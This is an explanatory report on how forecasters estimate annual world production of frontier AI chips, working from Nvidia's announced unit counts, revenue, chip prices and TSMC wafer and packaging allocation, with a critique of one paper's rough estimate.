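# Estimating annual world production of frontier AI chips from Nvidia's sales, market share and wafer allocation

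## What counts as a frontier AI chip, and why is there no official production figure?

An AI chip is a processor built for data centres to train or run large artificial-intelligence models. The best-known examples are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia and the tensor processing units (TPUs) of Google. Both do the same simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, on many numbers at once. No company, government or trade body publishes a count of the world's annual production of these chips, so forecasters infer it, usually starting with figures for Nvidia, the largest seller.

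A frontier AI chip is an AI chip of the current or previous top generation, so the category changes as new generations ship. In 2025 it covered Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the older Hopper chips. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is now shipping to cloud companies, which pushes Hopper out of the category. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a forecast of how many mind-like AI systems people might one day run, similarly counts top-of-the-line processors that suit AI models, including the GPUs and TPUs designed for data centres. Gaming cards, phone processors and the chips in self-driving cars fall outside this definition, even though some people run AI models on gaming cards.

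### From wafer to data centre

Production of a Blackwell chip begins at TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips designed by other firms. TSMC forms the circuits on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. It calls the disc a logic wafer if the circuits perform calculations. The wafer is then cut into rectangular pieces called dies. AI dies are large, so a wafer yields dozens of usable ones at most. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that 50 to 85% of dies made on advanced processes pass testing, with larger dies failing more often.

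A Hopper chip has one die. A Blackwell chip has two joined together, because each is already about as big as a lithography machine can print in one exposure and Nvidia wanted a larger processor. Nvidia says the two dies in Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 upgrade, have 208 billion transistors in total and exchange data so fast that software treats them as a single GPU.

The dies need memory close by, so the chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Only three companies make HBM in quantity: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A standard Blackwell chip has 192 gigabytes of HBM and a Blackwell Ultra has 288, compared with 80 on the first Hopper model, the H100.

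TSMC then joins logic and memory in a process called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the main step, in which the logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries very dense, short wiring between them. The finished component is called a package. Interposers are also made on 300-millimetre wafers, several to a wafer, so the industry measures packaging capacity in wafers a month. Interposer wafers are separate from the logic wafers that TSMC cuts into dies, so a figure for "Nvidia's wafers" is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind it counts. When packaging fails, the dies and memory already attached are scrapped too.

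Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer is complete about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Chip output is limited by whichever of three inputs is scarcest: logic wafers, packaging or HBM. Packaging was the scarcest from late 2024 to early 2025, when four American designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. As TSMC expanded CoWoS capacity, HBM became the scarcest, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027.

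The package next goes onto a circuit board. In Nvidia's most popular format, two Blackwell packages share a board with one ordinary processor, a combination Nvidia calls a "superchip". A rack holds 36 superchips, so its chips could be counted as 36 superchips, 72 packages or 144 dies. The usual convention is to count packages, but Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, counted dies when he gave sales figures in late 2025.

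Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, but firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of them. The buyers are mainly hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest fleets of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

### Who designs the chips and who makes them

Designing an AI chip and manufacturing it are separate businesses. According to Epoch AI, five designers account for the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. They differ considerably in how they get their chips made and in what outsiders can learn about them. The table draws mainly on *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the notes to Epoch AI's dataset of chip sales.

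| Designer | Chips | Production | Main users | Public evidence on volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs | TSMC | Cloud companies and AI developers | Data-centre revenue; a few statements of units |
| Google | TPUs | Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC | Google and its cloud customers | Broadcom's AI revenue |
| Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs, with help from Marvell and Alchip; TSMC | Anthropic, then Amazon itself | The size of a few large data centres |
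| AMD | Instinct GPUs | TSMC | Mostly Meta and Microsoft | Data-centre revenue that includes ordinary server processors |
| Huawei | Ascend | Dies from TSMC and imported HBM, until export controls tightened | Chinese customers | Analysts' estimates |

Cambricon, Meta and Microsoft have smaller AI chip programmes. Cambricon, like Huawei, designs its chips in China, and Epoch AI judges that Meta and Microsoft make far fewer than Google or Amazon. A world total that counts only the five large designers will therefore be slightly low.

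Four of the five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) still rely on TSMC, which gives forecasters a basis for their estimates. All four draw on the same supply of logic wafers and the same packaging lines, so capacity used for one company's chips is unavailable to the others.

### Ordered, made, shipped, installed

People who quote chip numbers often mix up five quantities: chips ordered, chips made, chips shipped, chips installed, and the total in use.

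Customers order chips before TSMC has made them, and Nvidia commits to purchases from its suppliers. Those supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than three times the quarter's revenue, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The commitments are poor evidence of how many chips exist, though they are good evidence of what Nvidia expects to sell.

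The number of chips made can also differ substantially from the number shipped. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20, a weakened Hopper chip, to China, and Nvidia wrote down stock that Epoch AI estimates at 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia held around 700,000 H200s, a stronger Hopper model, at the end of the same year. These chips had already used up wafers, memory and packaging, but a count based on sales leaves them out. Together they come to 1.3 million or more, which is a large gap against a world total of several million chips a year, even though both models are much weaker than a Blackwell.

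Chips have to be installed after they ship, and the delay varies. The cloud company CoreWeave put it at about three months in May 2025 and at a matter of weeks by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates the effect of this delay. By the end of 2025, designers had sold chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. About 16 million H100s' worth was running at that point if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Nvidia may also record revenue when a server maker takes the chips, which would put the sale even earlier.

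The total in use is all the chips accumulated over several years, minus those their owners have retired. People can easily mistake it for a year's production because the two are closer in size than in most industries. By the same Epoch AI estimate, the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of that computing power at the end of the year was new.

Forecasters who estimate production are trying to count the chips made worldwide in one year. Because most of the evidence concerns sales, they usually use shipments as a proxy. The more careful ones then add the chips left in stock.

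### Why nobody publishes a count

"It isn't completely clear how many chips are built each year," Shiller writes, adding that producers are not fully transparent. Part of the reason is that listed companies have to report revenue, which they break down by business segment. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. The summary by secwatch.observer splits the data-centre figure into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from other clouds, industry and enterprises. These figures don't give the number of chips or separate Blackwell from Rubin, and data-centre revenue also includes cables and switches. AMD combines its AI chips with its server processors in one segment. Companies also report inventory as a sum of money, at manufacturing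 cost.

Google's and Amazon's chip production is harder to estimate because they design chips chiefly for their own data centres. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom and then uses them or rents out time on them, so it has no chip sales to report. Broadcom reports its revenue from AI semiconductors, but that figure also includes networking equipment and chips for other customers. Epoch AI (2026) notes that Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic, but those sales will reveal only part of the total. For Amazon, You and colleagues had to start from two data-centre campuses, whose size Epoch AI had estimated from satellite images and Amazon's statements. They judged that the two campuses might hold about half of all Trainium2 chips.

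Estimates differ even more for Huawei. The estimates of its 2025 production that You and colleagues collected range from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 805,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The low figure may cover only chips made entirely within China, which would explain some of the difference.

The companies' calendars do not line up either. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its third quarter of fiscal 2027 ran from late July to late October 2026. Broadcom's year ends around the start of November. Estimating a world total for a calendar year therefore means splitting these quarters and assuming how sales were spread within each. Nvidia's current quarter also has an extra week, which adds about 8% to the selling time. Because weeks pass between packaging and sale, many of the chips Nvidia sells in January were made the previous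 year.

TSMC could settle most of this, since it makes nearly all the chips, but it does not disclose how much each customer gets. It publishes its wafer revenue by manufacturing process, which reveals little about AI chips because phones and personal computers use the same processes. Epoch AI estimates that the four large American designers of AI chips used only about a tenth of advanced logic capacity in 2025. Packaging capacity would be far more informative because AI chips take most of it, but TSMC does not publish it. Outsiders depend on analysts' figures for the number of wafers TSMC can package in a month.

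### How forecasters fill the gap

There are three ways to estimate world production. The simplest is to take the number of units a company has announced, in practice Nvidia, and scale it up to the world. Another is to work out how much of a company's AI chip revenue came from each model, then divide by the average price of a chip. The third is to multiply the packaging wafers allotted to a designer by the number of packages that fit on each wafer, then subtract the packages that fail. These methods share some inputs, so agreement between them can be less reassuring than it looks. Epoch AI, for example, derives its figures for wafer use from its own revenue-based estimates of chip sales, so it has to check them against figures from outside analysts such as JP Morgan.

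Shiller estimates yearly output from announced units and uses it as the basis for a long projection. Multiplying yearly output by the speed of a chip gives the computing power added worldwide each year. Assumptions about growth and how long chips last then give the total for any year up to 2050. In the most cautious scenario, output never rises, and the stock levels off at roughly seven times one year's production. Shiller allows that anywhere from 0.001% to 10% of total computing power might run digital minds, a range so wide that a factor-of-two error in the number of chips hardly matters.

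Other uses require more precise figures. Epoch AI divides the computing power of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the world total to see how much they can grow before chip production limits them, and gets a share of 20 to 30% for the end of 2025, depending on the installation delay. Export policy requires still more precision. A recent American rule on sales of the H200 to China requires evidence that the exports will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to customers in the United States, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists that test among the purposes of its data. An official applying the rule has to know how many wafers and how much memory a batch of H200s would use, and how much of each the world has to spare.

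## How does the rough estimate get from Nvidia's sales to a world total?

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller estimates world production from three figures. Nvidia has sold 3.5 million Blackwell chips, those chips make up 75% of Nvidia's yearly capacity, and Nvidia has 80% of the world's capacity, measured in computing power. Shiller concludes that the world makes the equivalent of about five million Blackwell chips a year.

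Let S be the number of Blackwell chips sold, b Blackwell's share of Nvidia's output, m Nvidia's share of world output, and N the world total. Nvidia's output is then m × N, and the Blackwell part of it is b × m × N, which has to equal S. Rearranging gives:

N = S / (b × m)

With Shiller's inputs, b × m is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, so the Blackwell chips are 60% of world output and the world total is 3.5 million / 0.60 = 5.8 million Blackwell-equivalents. One Blackwell-equivalent is the peak speed of a B200, the standard Blackwell model, so a slower chip counts as a fraction of a unit.

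Only 3.5 million of the 5.8 million comes from an announced number. The formula adds about 1.2 million each for the rest of Nvidia's output and for all other designers combined, so 40% of the total depends on the two shares.

Shiller gives the answer as "about" five million, which is 14% below the nearly six million that the stated inputs produce, and does not explain the difference. To get exactly five million, b × m would have to be 0.70, which would mean raising Nvidia's share from 80% to 93% if Blackwell's stayed the same. "About" can cover a gap of that size in a rough estimate, but anyone reusing the five million should know the gap is there.

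### Where the three inputs come from

Shiller cites Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says orders for 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs exclude Meta* (2025) for the 3.5 million. According to the article, Jensen Huang told financial analysts at Nvidia's March 2025 developer conference that the four largest cloud companies had ordered as many as 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs. Shiller therefore treats orders as sales, and those orders came from only some of Nvidia's customers.

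Shiller adds that these sales exhausted Nvidia's ability to meet demand for a year. The calculation needs this claim because sales measure Nvidia's capacity only if it sold everything it could make. The claim fits an October 2024 Data Center Dynamics story about a client note by Joseph Moore, an analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley, which had just hosted Huang. Moore wrote that Blackwell was "booked out 12 months", so new customers would have to wait until late 2025. This is decent evidence of a shortage, but it came five months before the order figure and does not include the number of chips the twelve months would yield.

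Shiller gives two reasons for the 80%: Nvidia's large share of wafer production and its "command over the market". Shiller gives no number for the second. For the first, Shiller links to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025*, which covers a Morgan Stanley projection from February 2025. The bank expected Nvidia to use 535,000 of the 688,000 wafers going into AI processors that year, and Shiller appears to have rounded the 77% up to 80%. The bank put Nvidia's share for 2024 at only 51%. Because the share can change that much in a year, the 80% should be used for one year's calculation at most.

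Shiller gives no source for the 75%, introducing it only with "if we take". Earlier in the same paragraph, Shiller mentions that new architectures replace older ones, but only to explain why yearly output is hard to know. The Morgan Stanley projection offers a partial check. It assigned 220,000 of Nvidia's wafers, or 41%, to the B200. The rest were for chips including the B300 (Blackwell Ultra) and the Hopper models H100 and H200, so Blackwell's share of Nvidia's wafers was above 41%. That is consistent with a share of 75%, but also with 50% or 95%.

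Shiller's wording can also be read more generously, because it describes the 3.5 million chips, rather than Blackwell as a whole, as 75% of Nvidia's capacity. The other quarter could include Blackwell chips missing from the count as well as Hoppers. Nothing in the paper indicates that Shiller chose the 75% figure to account for those missing chips.

All the rounding lowers the total. The formula gives 6.2 million with the figures from the linked articles (3.6 million and 77%) and the same assumed 75%.

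### What Shiller needed the number for

Shiller used two methods to estimate how many digital minds (AI systems with traits such as agency, personality and intelligence) might exist by 2050. The first estimates demand for each possible use, such as virtual friends and AI employees. The second estimates how many minds the world's chips could run, based on the total computing power available, the fraction that goes to digital minds, and the amount each mind needs.

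The figure of five million chips affects only the total. It is the 2025 starting point (roughly 10²² FLOP/s of new capacity a year) for the projection to 2050. The growth assumptions multiply that starting point, so if it is 20% too low, every later year is also 20% too low.

The projection also leaves out every chip sold before 2025. Shiller notes this and argues that it is unlikely to change the results radically because the market is growing so fast. That seems right, since Epoch AI estimates that about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 was added that year. The omission therefore removes about a third of the stock at first, and a much smaller share once production has grown.

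Shiller writes of the chip count, "While this is a very rough estimate, our chief uncertainties lie elsewhere." For example, Shiller's values for the computing power one mind needs differ by a factor of about 700, from 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, based on a small language model, to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, based on a human brain. A quick calculation was sensible because Shiller concludes only that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds, which would hold even if the chip count were far off.

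### The assumptions behind the formula

The formula is correct as arithmetic, but its result can be wrong if an input measures something other than what the formula requires. Shiller's estimate depends on five assumptions, none of which the paper states explicitly.

1. *S counts whole chips.* If Huang was counting dies, of which each standard Blackwell package has two, S is half as large and the world total drops to 2.9 million.

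2. *S covers all buyers.* According to Reuters, the 3.6 million left out Meta, smaller cloud companies and startups, and Huang said that it "under-represented the demand" for that reason. The missing customers are a large group. A year later, as reported in Semafor's *Nvidia expects $1 trillion in chip orders through 2027* (2026), Huang put the five largest hyperscalers at 60% of Nvidia's business, which leaves 40% for everyone else. Leaving out buyers makes N too low, whereas mistaking dies for chips makes it too high, so the two errors would partly cancel.

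3. *S spans one year.* An order figure does not by itself include a delivery date. Forrester's *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, a research firm's account of the same conference, supplies one: Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were to buy nearly 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs in 2025. If deliveries had instead taken fifteen months, a year's worth of the 3.5 million would be 2.8 million, and N would be 4.7 million. The two shares have to describe the same twelve months too, which matters when Nvidia's share is changing as quickly as Morgan Stanley projected.

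4. *b and m are in the same unit as S.* Because the answer is in Blackwell-equivalents, both shares have to be shares of computing power. Shiller specifies this for Nvidia's share of the world but refers only to "Nvidia's capacity" for Blackwell's share. Suppose the 75% is a share of packages. Nvidia then made about 1.2 million Hoppers alongside its 3.5 million Blackwells. By the paper's own table, an H100 has 44% of a B200's peak speed when both work with 16-bit numbers, so the Hoppers add only 0.5 million Blackwell-equivalents. Nvidia's total becomes 4.0 million and the world's 5.0 million. This matches the paper's answer, but Shiller mentions no such adjustment and the match may be a coincidence. There is a similar problem with m, since the evidence for it is a share of wafers. A share of wafers equals a share of computing power only if all designers get the same computing power out of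 a wafer.

5. *Sales equal production.* A count of sales leaves out whatever Nvidia still holds in stock, including raw materials and half-finished chips. Epoch AI therefore adjusts its sales figures for Nvidia and AMD, using the yearly change in the inventory on each company's balance sheet. Shiller makes no such correction, so N comes out too low in a year when stocks grow. Using orders can push the error the other way, because customers order chips that TSMC has yet to make.

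### Why a small share magnifies errors

An error in S changes N by the same percentage, so if S is 10% too high, N is too. The formula divides by the shares, so the effect of an error in a share depends on how large the error is relative to that share. An error of the same number of percentage points therefore changes N more when the share is small.

Nvidia is a good starting point because the evidence on its sales is better and because, as it is the largest seller, an error of a few percentage points in its share changes the world total less. A forecaster who puts Nvidia's share at 80% when it is really 75% multiplies its output by 1.25 instead of 1.33 and gets a world total 6% too low. Morgan Stanley expected Google to use about 10% of AI wafers in 2025. If Google's true share is 5%, a forecaster who starts from Google multiplies its output by 10 instead of 20 and gets half the true world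 total.

Shiller gives up part of that advantage by starting from Blackwell alone, because the formula then divides by 60% instead of 80%, and the 60% is the product of two uncertain numbers. The formula gives 7.7 million if both shares are really ten points lower than Shiller assumed, at 65% and 70%, and 4.6 million if both are ten points higher. An error of the same size in the shares can therefore move the estimate further above 5.8 million than below it.

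The problem gets worse as a chip generation ages. Now that Rubin is shipping, Blackwell's share of Nvidia's output will fall, so any estimate scaled up from Blackwell sales will have to divide by a smaller share each year. Repeating the calculation for 2026 or 2027 would require counting Rubin chips as well.

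## What did Nvidia's announced chip numbers count?

Nvidia announced totals for its AI chips at two conferences in 2025, one in March and one in October. Both times Jensen Huang counted each of the two dies in a Blackwell package as a GPU, so the number of chips is half the headline figure. The March total covers orders from four customers, while the October total covers shipments to every market except China. In 2026 Nvidia's main sales announcements have been in dollars.

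### March 2025: orders from four cloud companies

Huang's keynote in San Jose on 18 March 2025 included a slide comparing 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024 with 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs "so far" in 2025. Notes on the slide, which NVIDIA later published, restrict the figures to the "Top 4 US CSPs" (cloud service providers) and specify "2-GPUs per Chip". Here a GPU is one die and a chip is a whole package, so the 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs amount to 1.8 million packages.

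The 1.3 million Hoppers need no halving, because each Hopper package has a single die. The slide shows 2.8 times as many Blackwells as Hoppers for the four companies, but the ratio in packages is only 1.4. Die counts are a poor guide to the number of chips, but they have a use beyond marketing because they better reflect how much silicon customers were buying. Huang said a Blackwell has twice as many transistors as an H200.

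These were orders, and Nvidia could not have delivered that many by then. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains its chip-sales estimates, puts Blackwell revenue at $11 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2025, when the chip had only just started shipping. At the $30,000 to $40,000 apiece that Huang had quoted a year earlier, that revenue would correspond to roughly 300,000 packages.

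Shiller took the 3.5 million from the Reuters story about these orders. Reuters said the orders were for "graphics processors" and did not mention dies, so someone relying on the story had no reason to halve the number. Halving it lowers Shiller's world total to about three million.

### October 2025: three million chips shipped

Huang gave a second set of totals in Washington on 28 October 2025. *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), Investing.com's transcript of the keynote, quotes him as saying that Nvidia had "already shipped" six million Blackwells in "three and a half quarters of production". He put Hopper at four million GPUs over its entire life, and said the total for Blackwell and the first Rubin chips through 2026 would be 20 million.

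Huang's spoken words alone are ambiguous. He referred to six million "of the Blackwells" and then said that each Blackwell "has two GPUs in it in one large package". A reader of the transcript could reasonably conclude that Nvidia had shipped six million packages containing twelve million dies.

The slide Huang was showing labelled the six million as GPUs, with a note in small text that Blackwell and Rubin have two GPUs per chip. Epoch AI therefore reads the figure as three million packages. It also considered whether the doubling might refer to the two packages on a superchip, but rejected that.

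Other evidence supports the same reading. Later in the speech, Huang described part of a Rubin rack as holding "four Rubin packages, or eight Rubin GPUs". He also valued the 20 million at $500 billion, or $25,000 each. That would be a strangely low price for a package, since Huang had quoted $30,000 to $40,000 for a Blackwell. If each package counts as two GPUs, the figure becomes $50,000 for a package and its share of the networking equipment, which is plausible. Epoch AI's revenue model also puts Blackwell sales to that date at about 2.5 million packages, much closer to three million than to six million.

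Halving the count gives the number of packages only if every package has two dies. In March 2025 SemiAnalysis expected one server version of Blackwell Ultra to use single-die packages, and any sales of those would put the number of packages above three million. Epoch AI judges that racks of two-die packages are overwhelmingly the most popular format, so the correction should be small.

Huang described the totals as covering "just the West" and then, more narrowly, as "excluding China". Epoch AI uses the second description. Leaving out China affects the Hopper total most, because Nvidia made the H20 and the earlier H800 for Chinese customers. Analysts cited by Reuters put H20 shipments at about one million in 2024 alone, which would raise Hopper's lifetime total from four million to at least five million. Epoch AI lists no Chinese version of Blackwell, so including China would probably change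 the Blackwell total little.

Three million packages in three and a half quarters is a rate of 3.4 million a year. That is very close to Shiller's 3.5 million, but only because two errors in Shiller's figure nearly cancel. It counts dies instead of packages, and it leaves out some customers. The 3.4 million is a much better input for the formula because it covers actual shipments to nearly all buyers. But it averages over a period of fast growth, so the rate at the end of 2025 must have been higher.

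The March orders give a similar number. The four cloud companies ordered 1.8 million packages, and Huang later said that the five largest hyperscalers made up 60% of Nvidia's business. If the four companies had that same share, the total for all customers would be 3.0 million packages. Their share was presumably smaller than that of the top five, which would make the total somewhat larger.

The 20 million figure also suggests what Nvidia expected for 2026. Subtracting the six million dies already shipped leaves 14 million dies, or seven million packages, for the five quarters to the end of 2026. That is 1.4 million packages a quarter, or 5.6 million a year, about 60% above the average rate up to October. The same conversion applies to Rubin, because its standard version also has two dies.

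### An order book in dollars

Huang told the October audience that the $500 billion would arrive over "the next five quarters". Nvidia's finance team corrected this, as Zuhair (2025) reported in *NVIDIA's CEO "Misspoke" About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin*. The figure covers 2025 and 2026, including chips already shipped and networking products such as InfiniBand and NVLink. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) gives the same two-year period.

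Zuhair put the revenue still to come at $307 billion and the part already shipped at 30%. These figures are inconsistent, since $307 billion is 61% of the total, which would leave 39% shipped. The 30% matches the unit figures, because six million is 30% of 20 million, so it may be a share of dies that someone mistook for a share of revenue.

It is also unclear how much of the $500 billion was firm orders. In October Huang described it as business "on the books", but NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of the March 2026 keynote describes it more loosely as "very high confidence demand and purchase orders". So some of the 20 million units were probably sales that Nvidia expected but had no orders for yet.

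In that March 2026 keynote Huang raised the figure to "at least $1 trillion" through 2027, which Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) describes as revenue from Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Vera is the ordinary processor that Nvidia pairs with Rubin. Huang did not say how many chips that meant. At October's ratio of $50,000 a package it would be 20 million packages, assuming that the trillion, like the $500 billion, starts in 2025 and that neither the price of a package nor the share spent on networking changes with Rubin. The price and the networking share are both likely to change, so the estimate is too uncertain to use as a production figure.

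Nvidia does not seem to have updated its unit totals since. The closest figure is from January 2026, when it announced that Microsoft's new data centres would grow to "hundreds of thousands" of Vera Rubin superchips, but that is only one customer's plan. In July, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

When Rubin shipments began in the summer, Nvidia measured them by revenue. It expected to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in the quarter to October 2026, about a fifth of its data-centre revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. In November, Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). It also forecast revenue of $130 billion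 for the current quarter, excluding data-centre computing sales to China. The latest shipment total is so far more than a year old and includes no Rubin chips.

### How Nvidia changed what it calls a GPU

Nvidia's first Blackwell racks are called NVL72 because each connects 72 packages through NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection. In March 2025 the company planned to count dies instead of packages from Rubin onwards. The first Rubin rack, also with 72 packages but counted at two dies each, was to be called the NVL144. A later rack with 144 Rubin Ultra packages of four dies each was to be called the NVL576.

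SemiAnalysis's *NVIDIA GTC 2025 – Built For Reasoning* (2025) called this new way of counting the third rule of "Jensen math", after two that make speeds look higher. It predicted that the change would be annoying and need constant clarification.

Nvidia was already mixing the two methods in March 2025. One of its slides from that month counts 72 GPUs in a Blackwell rack, one per package, but the sales slide in the same set counts two per package. Another slide avoids the ambiguity by counting "GPU dies". It lists 85,000 dies in 600 Blackwell racks, or about 142 a rack, which is close to the expected 144. In October, Huang again said a Blackwell rack had 72 GPUs, then presented sales figures that counted 144.

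Nvidia stopped counting dies in its product names in January 2026, when it renamed the Vera Rubin NVL144 the Vera Rubin NVL72. Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, told reporters that the company was "just being consistent" with how it had talked about Blackwell, according to CRN Asia. Nvidia still used the name NVL72 in its November 2026 results.

The change went beyond the first Rubin rack, and two of the old names now refer to different machines. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie, Nishball and colleagues, 2026) lists an NVL144 as a single rack of 144 Rubin Ultra packages and an NVL576 as eight linked racks of 72 packages each. Under the 2025 names, an NVL144 had 72 packages and an NVL576 had 144. An order for 1,000 NVL144 racks could therefore mean 72,000 or 144,000 packages, depending on when it was written.

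Huang counted dies in Blackwell sales even though Blackwell racks were named for their number of packages, so product names don't show how he would count Rubin chips in a future sales total. If Nvidia announces such a total once Rubin Ultra is on sale, halving it may not be enough to convert it to packages, because the 2025 design for Rubin Ultra has four dies.

### How orders became shipments and dies became chips

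Some press reports of the March 2025 figures mistook orders for completed sales, and some missed that the figures counted dies rather than whole GPUs. Zuhair (2025), in *NVIDIA Has Sold Over Three Million Blackwell AI GPUs This Year*, made both mistakes by writing that Nvidia had managed to "ship out 3.6 million units" to the four cloud companies. Jander (2025), in *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories*, correctly explained that the figure meant 1.8 million packages with 3.6 million dies, but wrote that the companies had already bought them. Reuters correctly reported the figure as orders but didn't mention that it counted dies.

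The October figures were also misreported. The headline of Sun (2025), *Nvidia First Presents Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip*, describes 20 million Blackwell chips as "delivered". Nvidia had delivered three million packages, so the headline figure is almost seven times too high. It counts dies, includes Rubin, and treats sales expected by the end of 2026 as complete. The article itself correctly separates the six million shipped from the 20 million expected, but doesn't mention that these numbers count dies. Investing.com's summary of the keynote wrongly says that Nvidia "expects to ship" six million Blackwells in five quarters, although Huang says in the transcript below it that they had already shipped.

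The table converts Nvidia's announcements to packages where that is possible.

| Announcement | Headline number | Packages | Buyers covered | Period | Orders or shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, Hopper | 1.3 million GPUs | 1.3 million | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | 2024 | Purchases |
| March 2025, Blackwell | 3.6 million GPUs | 1.8 million | The same four | Orders placed by March 2025, mostly for delivery that year | Orders |
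| October 2025, Hopper | 4 million GPUs | 4 million | All except China | Since the launch in late 2022 | Shipments |
| October 2025, Blackwell | 6 million GPUs | 3 million | All except China | First three and a half quarters of production | Shipments |
| October 2025, Blackwell and early Rubin | 20 million GPUs, $500 billion | 10 million | All except China | 2025 and 2026 together | 3 million packages shipped; the rest orders and expected demand |
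| March 2026, Blackwell and Rubin | At least $1 trillion | Not given | Not stated | Through 2027 | Orders and expected demand |
| August 2026, Rubin | $20 billion | Not given | Not stated | Quarter to October 2026 | Sales forecast |

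## How can Nvidia's output be worked out from its revenue?

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales for every quarter since 2022 by dividing revenue by the price of a chip. It estimates that Blackwell made up about 70% of the packages Nvidia sold in 2025 and close to 90% of their computing power. Shiller assumed 75%.

### The steps of the model

1. *Take compute revenue.* Epoch AI begins with the part of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that comes from chips and servers, without networking. In the first three quarters of fiscal 2026 (late January to late October 2025), compute brought in $111.0 billion of the $131.4 billion total.

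2. *Remove software and cloud services.* Compute revenue includes AI software and Nvidia's own cloud service, which together earned about $2 billion in 2024, against roughly $100 billion for compute as a whole. Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95 to 99%. The cloud service mostly runs on chips that Nvidia has sold to other companies and rents back, so treating its revenue as chip sales would count those chips twice.

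3. *Split the rest by chip model.* Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives drop figures when they present results. They said, for example, that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Epoch AI fills the gaps by judgement and ignores minor products such as the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU, so the model counts L40 revenue as H100 revenue.

4. *Divide by the average price.* This is the weakest step, because Nvidia has no public price list and large customers negotiate.

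5. *Move the result to calendar quarters.* Nvidia's quarters end about four weeks into a calendar quarter. Epoch AI assumes that chips sell at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter and reassigns them by date. The assumption is slightly wrong whenever sales are growing, since more of the chips then sell towards the end.

Epoch AI is more confident in its Nvidia figures than in those for any other designer. Even so, for most of the 90% confidence intervals in its chip data, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

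### What a chip costs

| Chip | Price range in the model | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | Server prices of about $34,000 per chip during a shortage |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | SemiAnalysis reports of $20,000–24,000 for the chip alone |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | Eight-chip H100 servers at $190,000, or under $24,000 per chip |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | Reuters reports of $12,000–15,000 a card |
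| H20, 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | Analysts' estimate of one million sold in 2024 for over $12 billion |
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | Rack prices, less networking |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | The GB200 range plus 10 to 20% |

GB200 and GB300 are Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra chips sold as superchips. Epoch AI uses the superchip prices for all Blackwells because most customers buy them in that form.

The Hopper ranges for 2024 and 2025 are higher than most of the reported prices, partly because the H200 has 61 gigabytes more memory than the H100. The extra memory costs Nvidia about $1,000. To keep its gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia would have to raise the price by four times that, or $4,000.

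The other reason is the server premium, the extra revenue Nvidia earns per chip when it sells a complete server with processors, boards and cooling. In one breakdown, an eight-chip H100 server, including networking, is priced 38% above its GPUs alone. Dividing revenue by the bare chip price would overcount chips badly if Nvidia sold them all this way, but Dell, Supermicro and others assemble most servers. A 2023 article estimated that Nvidia's own H100 servers brought in about 20% of its data-centre revenue, in which case the other server parts accounted for less than a tenth of that revenue. Epoch AI sets its price ranges wide enough to cover the premium rather than modelling it separately.

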